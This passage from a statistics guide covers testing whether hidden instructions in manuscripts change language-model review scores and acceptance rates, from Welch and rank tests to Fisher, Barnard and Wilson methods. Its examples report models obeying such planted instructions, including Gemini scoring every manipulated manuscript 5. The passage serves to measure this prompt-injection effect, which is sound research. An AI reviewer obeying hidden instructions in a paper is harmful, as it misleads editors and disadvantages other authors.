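A single reference run per round can detect only large changes. If the experimenter compares the acceptance rate in the first 15 rounds with that in the last 15, the standard error of the difference is about 18 percentage points, so even a change of 30 points could go unnoticed. Anthropic's own tests missed the faults of 2025 at first, partly because the results were noisy. A reference prompt that looks stable is therefore weak evidence that the service was stable. Subtracting the reference score from the other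 scores in the round doesn't help either, because the differences between conditions stay the same.

### A round term in the analysis

If the calls ran in rounds, the analysis can use them. For scores, the usual model is

score = overall mean + effect of the condition + effect of the round + random error.

The round term absorbs whatever raised or lowered all the scores in a round, so the analysis compares the conditions within rounds. If every round is complete, omitting the term doesn't change the estimated differences between conditions. But drift between rounds then counts as random error, which makes the standard errors too large.

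How much the round term helps depends on the size of the drift. If runs in the same round have a standard deviation of 0.5, their variance is 0.25. The steady rise of 0.4 points adds about 0.013 to that, so including the round term reduces the standard error by only 3%. A jump of one point halfway through would add 0.25, doubling the variance, and omitting the term would then make the standard error 1.4 times as large. The term uses 29 of the 116 degrees of freedom, which hardly affects the result with this many runs. In a very small experiment, several neighbouring rounds can share one term.

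### What a good order can't do

Rotating the conditions protects the differences between them from drift, but not their individual acceptance rates. If a service accepts more than usual during the week of the experiment, all four rates may be too high. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading the runs evenly over at least one full week, with measurements every day and ideally every hour. That is sensible advice for reporting a model's general performance, but for comparing conditions it is less important than running them side by side.

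The difference between conditions can also change from one month to another. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. In the March 2023 version, an instruction to reason step by step raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, a gain of 24.4 percentage points. In the June version, the gain was only 0.1 points, because the model did not follow the instruction and answered in about four characters, down from more than 600. For GPT-3.5, the instruction lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in the March version and raised it by 15.8 points in the June version.

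These models are long out of date, and they were separate dated versions, so an experimenter could have told them apart from a log. But an experiment in March with a perfectly rotated run order would have measured the 24.4-point gain correctly and still misled anyone who relied on it in June. To find out whether an effect lasts, the experimenter has to repeat the whole experiment in other months. Each month then has the same role as a base input, and more runs within one month can't make up for testing only that month.

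## Testing differences in scores

Most experiments on review scores use some version of the *t*-test, which compares the difference between two averages with its standard error. The test is awkward to use with language models because they sometimes give the same score on every run, which leaves no variation for estimating the standard error. Another problem is that ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, so a rise from 2 to 3 may not mean as much as a rise from 4 to 5, and it isn't obvious what their average measures.

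### Welch's t-test

Choi and colleagues used Welch's version of the test, which estimates the spread of each group separately. For two groups with means *M*₁ and *M*₂, standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs,

*t* = (*M*₂ − *M*₁) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂).

How large *t* has to be for significance depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the data contain about the standard error:

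df = (*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)² / [(*s*₁²/*n*₁)²/(*n*₁ − 1) + (*s*₂²/*n*₂)²/(*n*₂ − 1)].

For Gemini 2.0 Flash under the neutral prompt, with the four manuscript versions pooled into 120 runs per group,

*t* = (5.00 − 2.50) / √(0.50²/120 + 0.00²/120) = 54.8.

The manipulated scores have no variance, so the test has only the control group's 119 degrees of freedom. The test treats runs as the unit of analysis, so its result applies only to these four texts.

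Welch's *t*-test assumes that the runs are independent and that the group averages would be normally distributed over many repeats of the experiment. In large samples the averages are close to normal even if the individual scores aren't. The older version, Student's *t*-test, also assumes that the two groups have the same variance, so it pools their variances into one estimate.

Pooling the variances can make the standard error badly wrong when the groups differ in both size and spread. Suppose the control group has 120 runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the manipulated group has 30 usable runs with a standard deviation of 1.0. The correct standard error is 0.18, but Student's formula gives 0.10 because most of the runs come from the less variable control group. The test then finds a false effect nearly 30% of the time instead of 5%. If the larger group has the larger spread, the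 formula overestimates the standard error and the test misses real effects.

Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) therefore recommend Welch's test as the default, since it controls false alarms better when the spreads differ and loses little when they don't. The data published with *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test* (De Winter, 2025) confirm this advantage for normal distributions, but they show too many false alarms when the scores are skewed and the groups differ in size. Curtis, a geneticist, raised a similar objection in *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's*, posted on the mailing list of the statistics program R. Scores near the top of a scale are usually skewed, so the warning applies to experiments like this one.

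The choice between Student's and Welch's *t*-tests matters much less if an experimenter makes the same number of runs in every cell. The two tests then give the same *t* and differ only in their degrees of freedom. For Gemini, Student's test has 238 degrees of freedom and Welch's has 119, which makes no important difference to the result.

### When a model gives the same score every time

With Gemini, one group is constant and the test rests entirely on the spread of the other. Claude 3 Haiku, whose control scores were all 4, is a more extreme case, because one four among its manipulated runs apparently supplies all the variation in 240 runs. The test statistic depends absurdly on that run:

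| Fours among the 120 manipulated runs | Difference in points | *t* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | undefined |
| 1 | 0.99 | 119 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 84 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 68 |

If the model had given a 5 every time, both variances would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. Some software stops with an error and some returns infinity, but neither result casts doubt on the effect. A permutation test still works. It compares the observed difference with the differences under other assignments of the labels "control" and "manipulated". With only five control runs that all score 4 and five manipulated runs that all score 5, there are 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five. Only two give a difference as large as one point in either direction, so *P* is 2/252 = .008.

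Standardised effect sizes fail in a more misleading way, because they produce a number that looks usable. Cohen's *d*, the best known, divides the difference in means by the pooled standard deviation, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. For the three models under the neutral prompt it gives:

| Model | Difference in points | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.50 | 7.1 |
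| GPT-4o mini | 1.71 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.99 | 15.4 |

The model whose score rose least has by far the largest *d*, because its scores hardly varied. The blog post *Always use Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test* recommends a related measure that does not pool the variances. That is sensible when group sizes differ, but when they are equal the two denominators are the same, so it doesn't help here. The difference in points is much easier to interpret than *d*.

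A constant group also produces a confidence interval of zero width for its mean. That interval is too narrow, because a model that gives a 5 in all 30 runs could still give a different score in another run. The bootstrap, which resamples the data by computer, has the same problem because every resample contains only fives.

One solution is to put an interval around the share of fives instead. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR conference blog post written in November 2024, recommends this kind of care for evaluations with only a hundred or so questions. It uses Wilson intervals, which keep a sensible width even when the observed share is 100%. For 30 fives out of 30, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 88.6% to 100%. At the lower end, the model's true mean would be 4.89 if the other 11.4% of runs all scored 4, and 4.55 if they all scored 1.

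The post also uses such an interval to reassess an earlier study by Mirzadeh and colleagues. They had changed details such as the numbers in 100 school mathematics problems to make 50 altered sets, and treated the variation in models' results between sets as noteworthy. Llama 3 8B solved 74 of the 100 original problems, and its accuracy on the altered sets ranged from about 69% to 81%. That range lies within the Wilson interval for 74 out of 100, which is 65% to 82%, so it is unremarkable.

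### Pairing the two versions of each input

With several base inputs, the analyst can compare the two versions of each one. The paired *t*-test uses only the differences. If *d̄* is their mean, *s*_d their standard deviation and *m* the number of inputs,

*t* = *d̄* / (*s*_d/√*m*), with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom.

These invented figures are average scores for five manuscripts of very different quality:

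| Manuscript | Control | Manipulated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

Welch's test treats the two columns as unrelated groups, so it counts the large differences in quality between manuscripts as noise. The standard error is 0.74, and a difference of 0.3 points gives *t* = 0.4 and *P* = .70. The paired test compares the two scores for each manuscript, which removes those differences in quality. On the same data, its standard error is 0.045, which gives *t* = 6.7 and *P* = .003.

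Miller gives the general rule for two models A and B that answer the same questions, and it works equally well for two versions of the same manuscripts:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

If the two sets of scores have the same variance, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by (1 − correlation), where the correlation is between the two sets across questions. In Miller's example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each set has a variance of 1/12, and the correlation is 0.5. The covariance is therefore 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/24. His formula subtracts twice the covariance, so pairing halves the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12, although he writes that it falls by a third, to 1/9. Pairing also halves the variance in his fictional comparison of two models on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each model's score has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points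 and the correlation is again 0.5, so pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.99 to 0.7 percentage points.

Pairing does not improve precision if the manipulation removes the differences between the inputs' scores. Gemini gave every manipulated manuscript a 5, regardless of quality, so the covariance between the original and manipulated scores is zero. Pairing helps most with small effects that leave the ranking of the manuscripts mostly intact, and those are the effects that need the precision.

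### Is it legitimate to average ordinal scores?

Statisticians and psychologists have argued for decades about whether a *t*-test is allowed on ratings when the distances between the levels are unknown, as on Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* describes one side of the dispute, relying on a review by Geoff Norman, a medical education researcher. Norman concluded from real and simulated data that tests such as the *t*-test can be used on ordinal ratings and are generally more robust than the alternatives.

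In *Five-Point Likert Items*, De Winter and Dodou (2010) used simulations to compare the *t*-test with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the scores. They defined 14 distributions of answers on a five-point scale and drew 10,000 pairs of samples for each combination. In most cases the two tests detected differences about equally often, but there were some large exceptions. In one comparison, between a two-peaked distribution and one concentrated in the middle, the *t*-test missed the difference 71% of the time with 200 answers per group, compared with 9% for Mann–Whitney. The *t*-test was much better for some comparisons involving a distribution with nearly all its answers at the two extremes. Neither test's false alarm rate exceeded the intended 5% by more than three percentage points.

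*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) examined every article in three leading psychology journals that mentioned "Likert". All those that analyzed ordinal data treated the ratings as ordinary numbers. The paper shows that this can produce false alarms, missed effects and even effects in the wrong direction, and that averaging several ratings doesn't fix the problem.

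Their argument starts from the idea that a rater has a latent opinion, an unobserved position on a continuous scale, and converts it to one of the available ratings. Suppose that the latent opinion varies from run to run along a normal curve, and that the rater rounds it to the nearest whole number from 1 to 5, with everything above 4.5 becoming a 5. For some invented means and spreads, the average ratings are:

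| Case | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| B | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.67 |
| C | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.85 |
| D | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.02 |

A and B have the same latent mean, but a *t*-test with enough runs will find a difference between them. C has a higher latent mean than A but a lower average rating. D's latent mean is higher still, yet its average is almost the same as A's. These mismatches occur because the scale stops at 5, so opinions far above the top count only as a 5, while those far below the mean lower the average in full. The blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2018) shows the same problem in real ratings of two films. The ordinary analysis and one based on latent opinions strongly support opposite conclusions, and the latent model fits the ratings much better.

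The two sides measured different things. De Winter and Dodou counted false alarms only for samples from identical distributions, as they note, so they never tested a case like A and B. Whether a difference between A and B is a false alarm depends on the question. If a conference ranks papers by average rating, the drop from 4.00 to 3.67 is a real disadvantage for the author, whatever the latent opinion. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) makes the related point that the assumptions behind a statistical test rarely include anything about the level of measurement. A *t*-test on ordinal scores can correctly detect a difference in averages, but it can't establish that the average was the right thing to compare.

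A language model can easily produce scores for which two tests give significant results in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives a manuscript a 3 on every control run. When the manuscript contains a hidden instruction, the model follows it in 60% of runs and gives a 4, but detects it in the other 40% and gives a 1. The mean falls from 3 to 2.8, even though a run with the instruction scores higher than a control run 60% of the time. With 300 runs per version, Welch's test, which compares means, shows a significant decrease (*P* = .02). The Brunner–Munzel test, which compares how often each version scores higher, shows a significant increase (*P* < .001). Both results are correct, so reporting only one would mislead the reader.

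Comparing the share of runs at or above each score in the two versions is a quick way to check whether the spacing of the scores could matter. If the manipulated version has the larger share at every score, its average will be higher under any numbering that keeps the categories in order. This condition holds for Gemini, because all its manipulated runs scored 5. It does not hold for the invented model, because manipulated runs are more likely to score at least 4 but less likely to score at least 3.

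### Mann–Whitney and Brunner–Munzel

Rank tests depend only on the order of the scores. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, shows the advantage with an invented trial of a therapy, with 10,000 patients in each group:

| | No improvement | Slight | Substantial | Symptom-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Treatment | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

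If the categories are scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, the averages are equal and Welch's test gives *P* > .999. If "no improvement" is scored 0 instead of 1, the treatment is significantly better (*P* = .005). Scoring "symptom-free" as 5 would favour the control group. A rank test shows no difference under any of the three codings.

The Mann–Whitney test compares every control run with every manipulated run and counts how often the manipulated run scores higher, with ties counting as half. Dividing this count by the number of comparisons estimates the probability that a manipulated run outscores a control run. If the manipulation makes no difference, this probability is 50%.

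The Mann–Whitney test calculates its *P* value by assuming that the two distributions are identical whenever there is no effect. That assumption fails if one version only makes the scores more variable. In one of Karch's simulations, neither group tended to score higher, but the groups differed fourfold in variance and twofold in size. The false alarm rate was about 9% instead of 5%, and larger samples didn't reduce it. With groups of equal size, the rate would have been about 6%. The test is also unreliable for comparing medians, although many textbooks describe it as a test of medians. In a simulation where the medians were equal but the shapes differed, the false alarm rate rose towards 100% as the samples grew.

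The Brunner–Munzel test estimates the same probability but, like Welch's test, allows the groups to differ in spread. It calculates the share of control runs that each manipulated run outscores, and the share of manipulated runs that outscore each control run. The squared standard error is the sum of the variances of these two sets of shares, each divided by the number of runs in its set. Karch found that the test is almost always at least as powerful as Mann–Whitney, except with skewed data and unequal groups. The standard version gives somewhat too many false positives in small samples, so he prefers a version that calculates the *P* value by reshuffling the data.

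The Brunner–Munzel test fails when every manipulated run scores higher than every control run. All the shares are then 100%, so their variance is zero and the formula divides by zero. This would happen with Gemini's whole-number scores, since a control group with a mean of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.50 can contain only twos and threes.

### Permutation tests

Permutation tests need no formula for the standard error. For paired inputs, the permutation test is the sign-flip test, which handles constant scores but can't reach significance with only four inputs. With many inputs, there are too many sign patterns to list, so a computer tries a random sample. Lecture slides by Riezler and Hagmann describe this method and define the *P* value as the share of sampled patterns that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. This rule gives a *P* value of zero if no sampled pattern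 does so, so it is better to add one to both the number of patterns that do and the total number sampled. With 9,999 sampled patterns, the lowest possible *P* value is then 1/10,000.

The null hypothesis of a test that shuffles single runs between two groups is that the two distributions are identical, so a difference in spread can make the result significant when the groups differ in size. Computing Welch's *t* for each shuffle, instead of the raw difference in means, largely fixes this.

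Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, apply the idea to whole texts. They collect several answers to the original prompt and several to an altered one, and measure how similar the answers are within the first set and between the two sets. Then they shuffle the answers to test whether the difference in similarity is larger than chance would produce. This test could detect that a hidden instruction changes the wording of reviews even if it doesn't change the scores. But it doesn't show whether the reviews became more favourable, and it isn't very sensitive. On eight models, most of them small and all now old, it detected between 2% and 23% of real changes with the allowed false alarm rate set at 5%.

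### Ordered regression

Liddell and Kruschke recommend modelling the latent opinion directly. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, explain how. The model places thresholds τ₁, τ₂ and so on along the latent scale, and the probability of category *k* is the area under a normal curve between two neighbouring thresholds:

Pr(score = *k*) = Φ(τ_k − η) − Φ(τ_{k−1} − η).

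Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, and η is the amount by which the condition shifts the latent opinion. With three categories, thresholds at −1 and 1 and no shift, the probabilities are 16%, 68% and 16%. A condition with η = 1 changes them to 2%, 48% and 50%. Fitting the model estimates the thresholds from the data, so there is no need to assume that the categories are equally spaced.

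A single ordered regression can model a whole factorial experiment, with terms for the provider, the prompt, the manipulation, their interactions and each base input. It can also let the spread of the latent opinion differ between conditions. This is essential because unequal spread caused the errors in the table of latent opinions, and the simplest version of the model holds the spread constant.

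This method's best-fitting shift is infinite if the manipulated and control scores don't overlap. Bayesian versions, which both pairs of researchers use, return a finite number, but the analyst's prior assumptions then largely determine it. The method also assumes a single normal curve, which won't fit the two peaks in scores from a model that either follows an instruction or detects it and lowers the author's score. The analyst should therefore compare the predicted share of each score with the observed share before trusting the result.

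### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the number of runs that gave each score in each cell. It takes up little space, and readers can calculate everything else from it. For an invented experiment with 30 runs per version of one manuscript, it might look like this:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 0 | 3.10 |
| Manipulated | 0 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 3.80 |

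The manipulated version scored 0.70 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.10, Welch's method). For every score, the share of runs at or above it is at least as large for the manipulated version as for the other, so no renumbering of the categories that keeps their order could make its average lower.

The third figure is the probability that a manipulated run outscores a control run. The manipulated run scores higher in 58% of the 900 possible comparisons between the two groups, ties in 29% and scores lower in 13%. Counting ties as half gives 72%, with a Brunner–Munzel interval of 60% to 85%. This figure doesn't depend on the spacing of the scores, and most readers will find it easier to understand than a standardised effect size, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's figure is 99.6% for a rise of one point, and Gemini's is 100%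 for a rise of two and a half.

If the experiment has several base inputs, the analyst should calculate the second and third figures separately for each input, average them over inputs, and base the interval on the variation between inputs. A paired *t*-test or a sign-flip test on the inputs' probabilities, after subtracting 50% from each, then uses the order of the scores and treats each input as the unit of analysis. The analyst should name the main test before the first run, because there are so many reasonable tests that anyone who tries them all will eventually find a significant result.

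## Testing differences in acceptance rates

Acceptance is a yes-or-no outcome, so each cell has two counts, the runs with a recommendation to accept and the runs without one. Fisher's exact test, which Choi and colleagues used, suits these data because it still works at rates of 0% and 100%, where the usual estimate of the standard error is zero.

### Fisher's exact test

Suppose that a model accepts a manuscript in none of 30 control runs and in 5 of 30 manipulated runs:

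| | Accepted | Not accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Manipulated | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 5 | 55 | 60 |

If the manipulation has no effect, all five acceptances fell among the 30 manipulated runs by chance. To calculate the probability of that, we hold all the totals fixed and assign the five acceptances at random to the 60 runs. There are C(60, 5) = 5,461,512 ways to choose five runs out of 60, and C(30, 5) = 142,506 of them contain only manipulated runs, so the probability is 142,506 / 5,461,512 = .026.

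In general, with *n*₁ control runs, *n*₂ manipulated runs and *m* acceptances in total, the probability that exactly *k* acceptances fall among the manipulated runs is

C(*n*₂, *k*) × C(*n*₁, *m* − *k*) / C(*n*₁ + *n*₂, *m*).

For the example, this gives:

| Acceptances among the manipulated runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | .026 | .151 | .323 | .323 | .151 | .026 |

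The two-sided *P* value is the sum of the probabilities of all tables that are no more likely than the observed one. Here those are the two tables with all five acceptances in one condition, so *P* = .052. With one more acceptance in the same condition, making it 6 of 30 against none, *P* falls to .024. If the model accepts all 30 manipulated runs and no control runs, *P* is 2 / C(60, 30), or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

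Some software instead doubles the probability of the smaller tail. The two rules agree when the groups have equal numbers of runs, because the probabilities are then symmetric, but they can differ slightly otherwise. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, compare 8 of 14 with 1 of 7 and get a *P* value of .159 from the first rule and .157 from the second. They also warn that the statistics programs R and SAS by default use the first rule for the *P* value and the second for the confidence interval, so the *P* value and interval can contradict each other when the result is near the significance threshold.

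### The smallest possible P value

With very few runs, even the largest possible difference in acceptance rates may not be significant. The third column of this table gives the *P* value when the model accepts every manipulated run and no control run. The last column gives the minimum number of manipulated runs it must accept for *P* to fall below .05 if it accepts no control runs.

| Runs per version | Ways to divide the runs | Smallest possible *P* | Acceptances needed |
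|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | .10 | Impossible |
| 4 | 70 | .029 | 4 |
| 5 | 252 | .008 | 4 |
| 10 | 184,756 | .00001 | 5 |
| 20 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6 |

With three runs per version, this test can't give a significant result, however large the manipulation's effect. Five runs per version are enough to detect a complete reversal on one manuscript.

### Why the test is cautious

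Counts are whole numbers, so the *P* value can take only certain values, and usually none of them is exactly 5%. In the example, the next possible value below .052 is .024. The test therefore gives false alarms less often than the 5% it allows. With 30 runs per version, it gives a false alarm only 2.7% of the time if both true acceptance rates are 50%, and 0.9% of the time if both are 10%. This strictness also makes the test miss more real effects.

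The test is conservative partly because it treats both sets of totals as fixed. In the experiment that made it famous, a woman tasted eight cups of tea, knowing that four had the milk poured in first. She therefore picked four cups, so both sets of totals were fixed. In a language-model experiment, the experimenter fixes the number of runs per version, but not the total number of runs in which the model accepts.

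George Barnard proposed a test in 1945 that does not treat the total number of acceptances as fixed. Suppose that a model accepts all of three manipulated runs and none of three control runs. If both versions have a true acceptance rate of one half, the probability of this result is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, and it is smaller for any other shared rate. Fisher's one-sided test gives a p-value of 1/20 for the same result.

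Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 x 2 Contingency Tables*, attributed the whole difference between 1/20 and 1/64 to one factor, the 20/64 probability of getting exactly three acceptances in six runs (20/64 × 1/20 = 1/64). The dispute is about whether the calculation should include this factor.

Yates thought a test should treat the total number of acceptances as fixed, because the total shows how informative the experiment is but gives almost no information about which version did better. He thought ignoring it would be as foolish as ignoring the total number of red cards in a card game. In the game, somebody deals five cards from each of two packs, and the players bet on whether the first hand has at least three more red cards than the second. The probability is about 5.5%. But a player who knows that the two hands contain five red cards in total should put it at 10.3%, and one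 who knows that they contain eight should put it at zero.

He also argued that, in an experiment with random assignment, the total number of people who fall ill is fixed if the inoculation does nothing, because the same people would have fallen ill whoever received it. The argument applies to language models if the experimenter randomizes the run order and assumes that, when the condition has no effect, the verdict in each time slot would have been the same under either label.

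Barnard gave up his test in 1949, but later statisticians revived the approach because it detects more real effects while keeping false alarms at or below 5%. Yates replied that this advantage matters mainly to people who treat 5% as a strict boundary, and that researchers should report the *P* value itself.

### Barnard, Boschloo and mid-*p*

With 30 runs per version, there are 31 × 31 = 961 possible pairs of acceptance counts. A Barnard-type test ranks these pairs by how strong the evidence for a difference is. For every possible acceptance rate that the two versions could share, it then adds up the probabilities of all pairs that rank at least as high as the observed one. The largest of these sums is the *P* value. The *barnard_exact* function in SciPy, a free Python library, ranks the pairs by the difference in acceptance rates divided by its standard error.

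Boschloo's test does the same but ranks the pairs by their Fisher *P* values. The mid-*p* version of Fisher's test is much simpler, because it just counts the observed table's probability (and that of any equally likely table) at half its value. For 0 of 30 against 5 of 30, the four tests give:

| Test | Two-sided *P* |
|---|---|
| Fisher | .052 |
| Boschloo | .027 |
| Fisher, mid-*p* version | .026 |
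| Barnard, ranked by standardized difference | .023 |

The same disagreement can occur with real data. *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables* (Lydersen, 2018) describes a trial of two adrenaline doses for children in cardiac arrest. One of the 34 children given the high dose survived for 24 hours, compared with 7 of the 34 given the standard dose. Fisher's test gives *P* = .054, and a Barnard-type test gives *P* = .028.

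Boschloo's test seems the best default for comparing a single pair of cells. It keeps the guarantee against false alarms, is always at least as powerful as the matching version of Fisher's test, and is available in SciPy. The mid-*p* version lacks this guarantee, but Fay and Hunsberger cite a study in which it typically kept the false-alarm rate within 5% in 90% to 95% of 3,125 situations.

They advise against choosing a test only for its power, because the most powerful tests can behave strangely. One test of Barnard's type gives *P* = .0496 for 5 of 9 against 7 of 7. If the second group gets one more observation, *P* rises either way, to .051 if it is a success and to .172 if it is a failure. As with scores, the experimenter should choose the test before the first run, because 0 of 30 against 5 of 30 is significant by three of the four tests but not by the fourth.

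### Intervals for one rate

A *P* value doesn't show how large a rate or a difference is, so each rate also needs a confidence interval. The textbook 95% interval is *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and the square root is the standard error. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are nearly normally distributed. When a model accepts in 0 of 30 runs, this interval has no width, like the one for constant scores, and when it accepts in 1 of 30, the interval starts below zero.

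The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error comes from *p* itself instead of *p̂*. Solving for *p* gives, with *z* = 1.96,

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the true rate at which a count at or below the observed one has a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which a count at or above it has a probability of 2.5%. For 0 of 30, the upper limit solves (1 − *p*)³⁰ = .025, which gives 11.6%.

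| 95% interval | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 3.3% to 30.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 11.4% | 7.3% to 33.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 11.6% | 5.6% to 34.7% |

A model that accepts the manuscript about one time in nine could therefore still produce thirty runs without an acceptance. In the medical experiment, no model recommended acceptance in any of its 120 control runs under the neutral prompt. If all four versions of the paper had the same true acceptance rate, that rate could still be about 3%.

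### The case against normal approximations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that researchers should stop using the textbook confidence interval, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing each model's true accuracy at random between 0% and 100%, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did badly in small samples.

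The textbook interval does much worse than this average at some acceptance rates. If a model's true acceptance rate is 10% and the experimenter makes 30 runs, the textbook interval contains the true rate only when the model accepts in 2 to 7 of them, which happens 81% of the time. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 97% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that all true rates are equally likely and updates that assumption with the data. They consider Clopper–Pearson unnecessarily wide. Their results on clustered questions are more worrying for experiments with several manuscripts. Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage.

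The main simulations give the Bayesian methods an advantage, however, because the true accuracies came from the same distribution that these methods assume. A correctly calculated Bayesian interval then has the right coverage on average by construction. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the textbook ones. The Wilson interval, which makes no assumption about which true rates are likely, also beat the textbook interval, so the case against the textbook interval doesn't depend on the Bayesian methods' advantage. Bowyer and colleagues also say that no fixed number of questions makes the approximation safe. With thousands of questions, though, all these methods give nearly the same answer.

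### An interval for a difference

For the difference between two rates, Robert Newcombe proposed an interval in 1998 that combines two Wilson intervals. Let the control rate be *p*₁ with Wilson limits *l*₁ and *u*₁, and the manipulated rate *p*₂ with limits *l*₂ and *u*₂. The limits for the difference *p*₂ − *p*₁ are

lower: (*p*₂ − *p*₁) − √[(*p*₂ − *l*₂)² + (*u*₁ − *p*₁)²]

upper: (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + √[(*u*₂ − *p*₂)² + (*p*₁ − *l*₁)²].

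For 0 of 30 against 5 of 30, the difference is 16.7 percentage points, with a Newcombe interval from 2.0 to 33.6. This interval excludes zero even though Fisher's *P* value is above .05, because Newcombe's method is less conservative than Fisher's test. For 0 of 30 against 30 of 30, the interval runs from 84 to 100 points, which is far more useful than a *P* value with sixteen zeros after the decimal point.

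With several manuscripts, the experimenter can calculate the difference in rates for each one and analyze those differences, as with scores.

### Matched verdicts: McNemar's test

Some experiments have many manuscripts but only one run per version. Each manuscript then provides a pair of verdicts, and Fisher's test is wrong because it treats the two verdicts as unrelated. McNemar's test uses only the manuscripts whose verdicts differ. Let *b* be the number that the model accepted only in the control version and *c* the number it accepted only in the manipulated version. If the manipulation does nothing, each of these manuscripts is equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. For large samples, the test compares

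*z* = (*c* − *b*) / √(*b* + *c*)

with a normal distribution. For small samples, binomial probabilities give an exact *P* value.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) illustrates this with 21 children tested for oversensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. One child had the condition only before the transplant and seven had it only after. The exact two-sided *P* value is 2 × (1 + 8)/2⁸ = .070. The mid-*p* version subtracts the probability of the observed split, 8/2⁸, which leaves .039. The normal approximation gives .034.

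They then calculated the false alarm rates of these tests in 9,595 situations with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it is stricter than the 5% limit requires. The mid-*p* version never exceeded 5%. The normal approximation exceeded 5% in 29% of the situations, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. They recommend the mid-*p* version for any sample size. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for assessing medical AI, also notes that this version is often preferred for small to moderate samples.

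McNemar's test detects only a net shift in one direction, so it would not suit the study by Tomazini and colleagues, who always used the hidden sentence to request the opposite of the first verdict. Suppose a model accepts 90 of 180 manuscripts at first and then reverses every verdict. There are 90 changes in each direction, so *z* is zero and the test finds no effect, even though the manipulation worked every time. This problem doesn't arise when every manuscript gets the same hidden request.

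### Tables for several manuscripts or providers

If an experiment has several runs per version on each of several manuscripts, every manuscript has its own 2 × 2 table. Adding the tables together and testing the totals counts the differences in quality between manuscripts as noise. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test avoids this by comparing the versions within each table before combining the results. Here is an invented example with two manuscripts:

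| Acceptances | Control | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Weak manuscript | 2 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Strong manuscript | 22 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Both | 24 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

The weak manuscript has 10 acceptances in total, so without an effect 5 of them should fall among the manipulated runs. There were 8, an excess of 3. The strong manuscript also has an excess of 3, since 25 acceptances would be expected and there were 28. For a table with *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs, *m* acceptances and *N* runs in total, the variance of this excess is

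*n*₁*n*₂*m*(*N* − *m*) / [*N*²(*N* − 1)],

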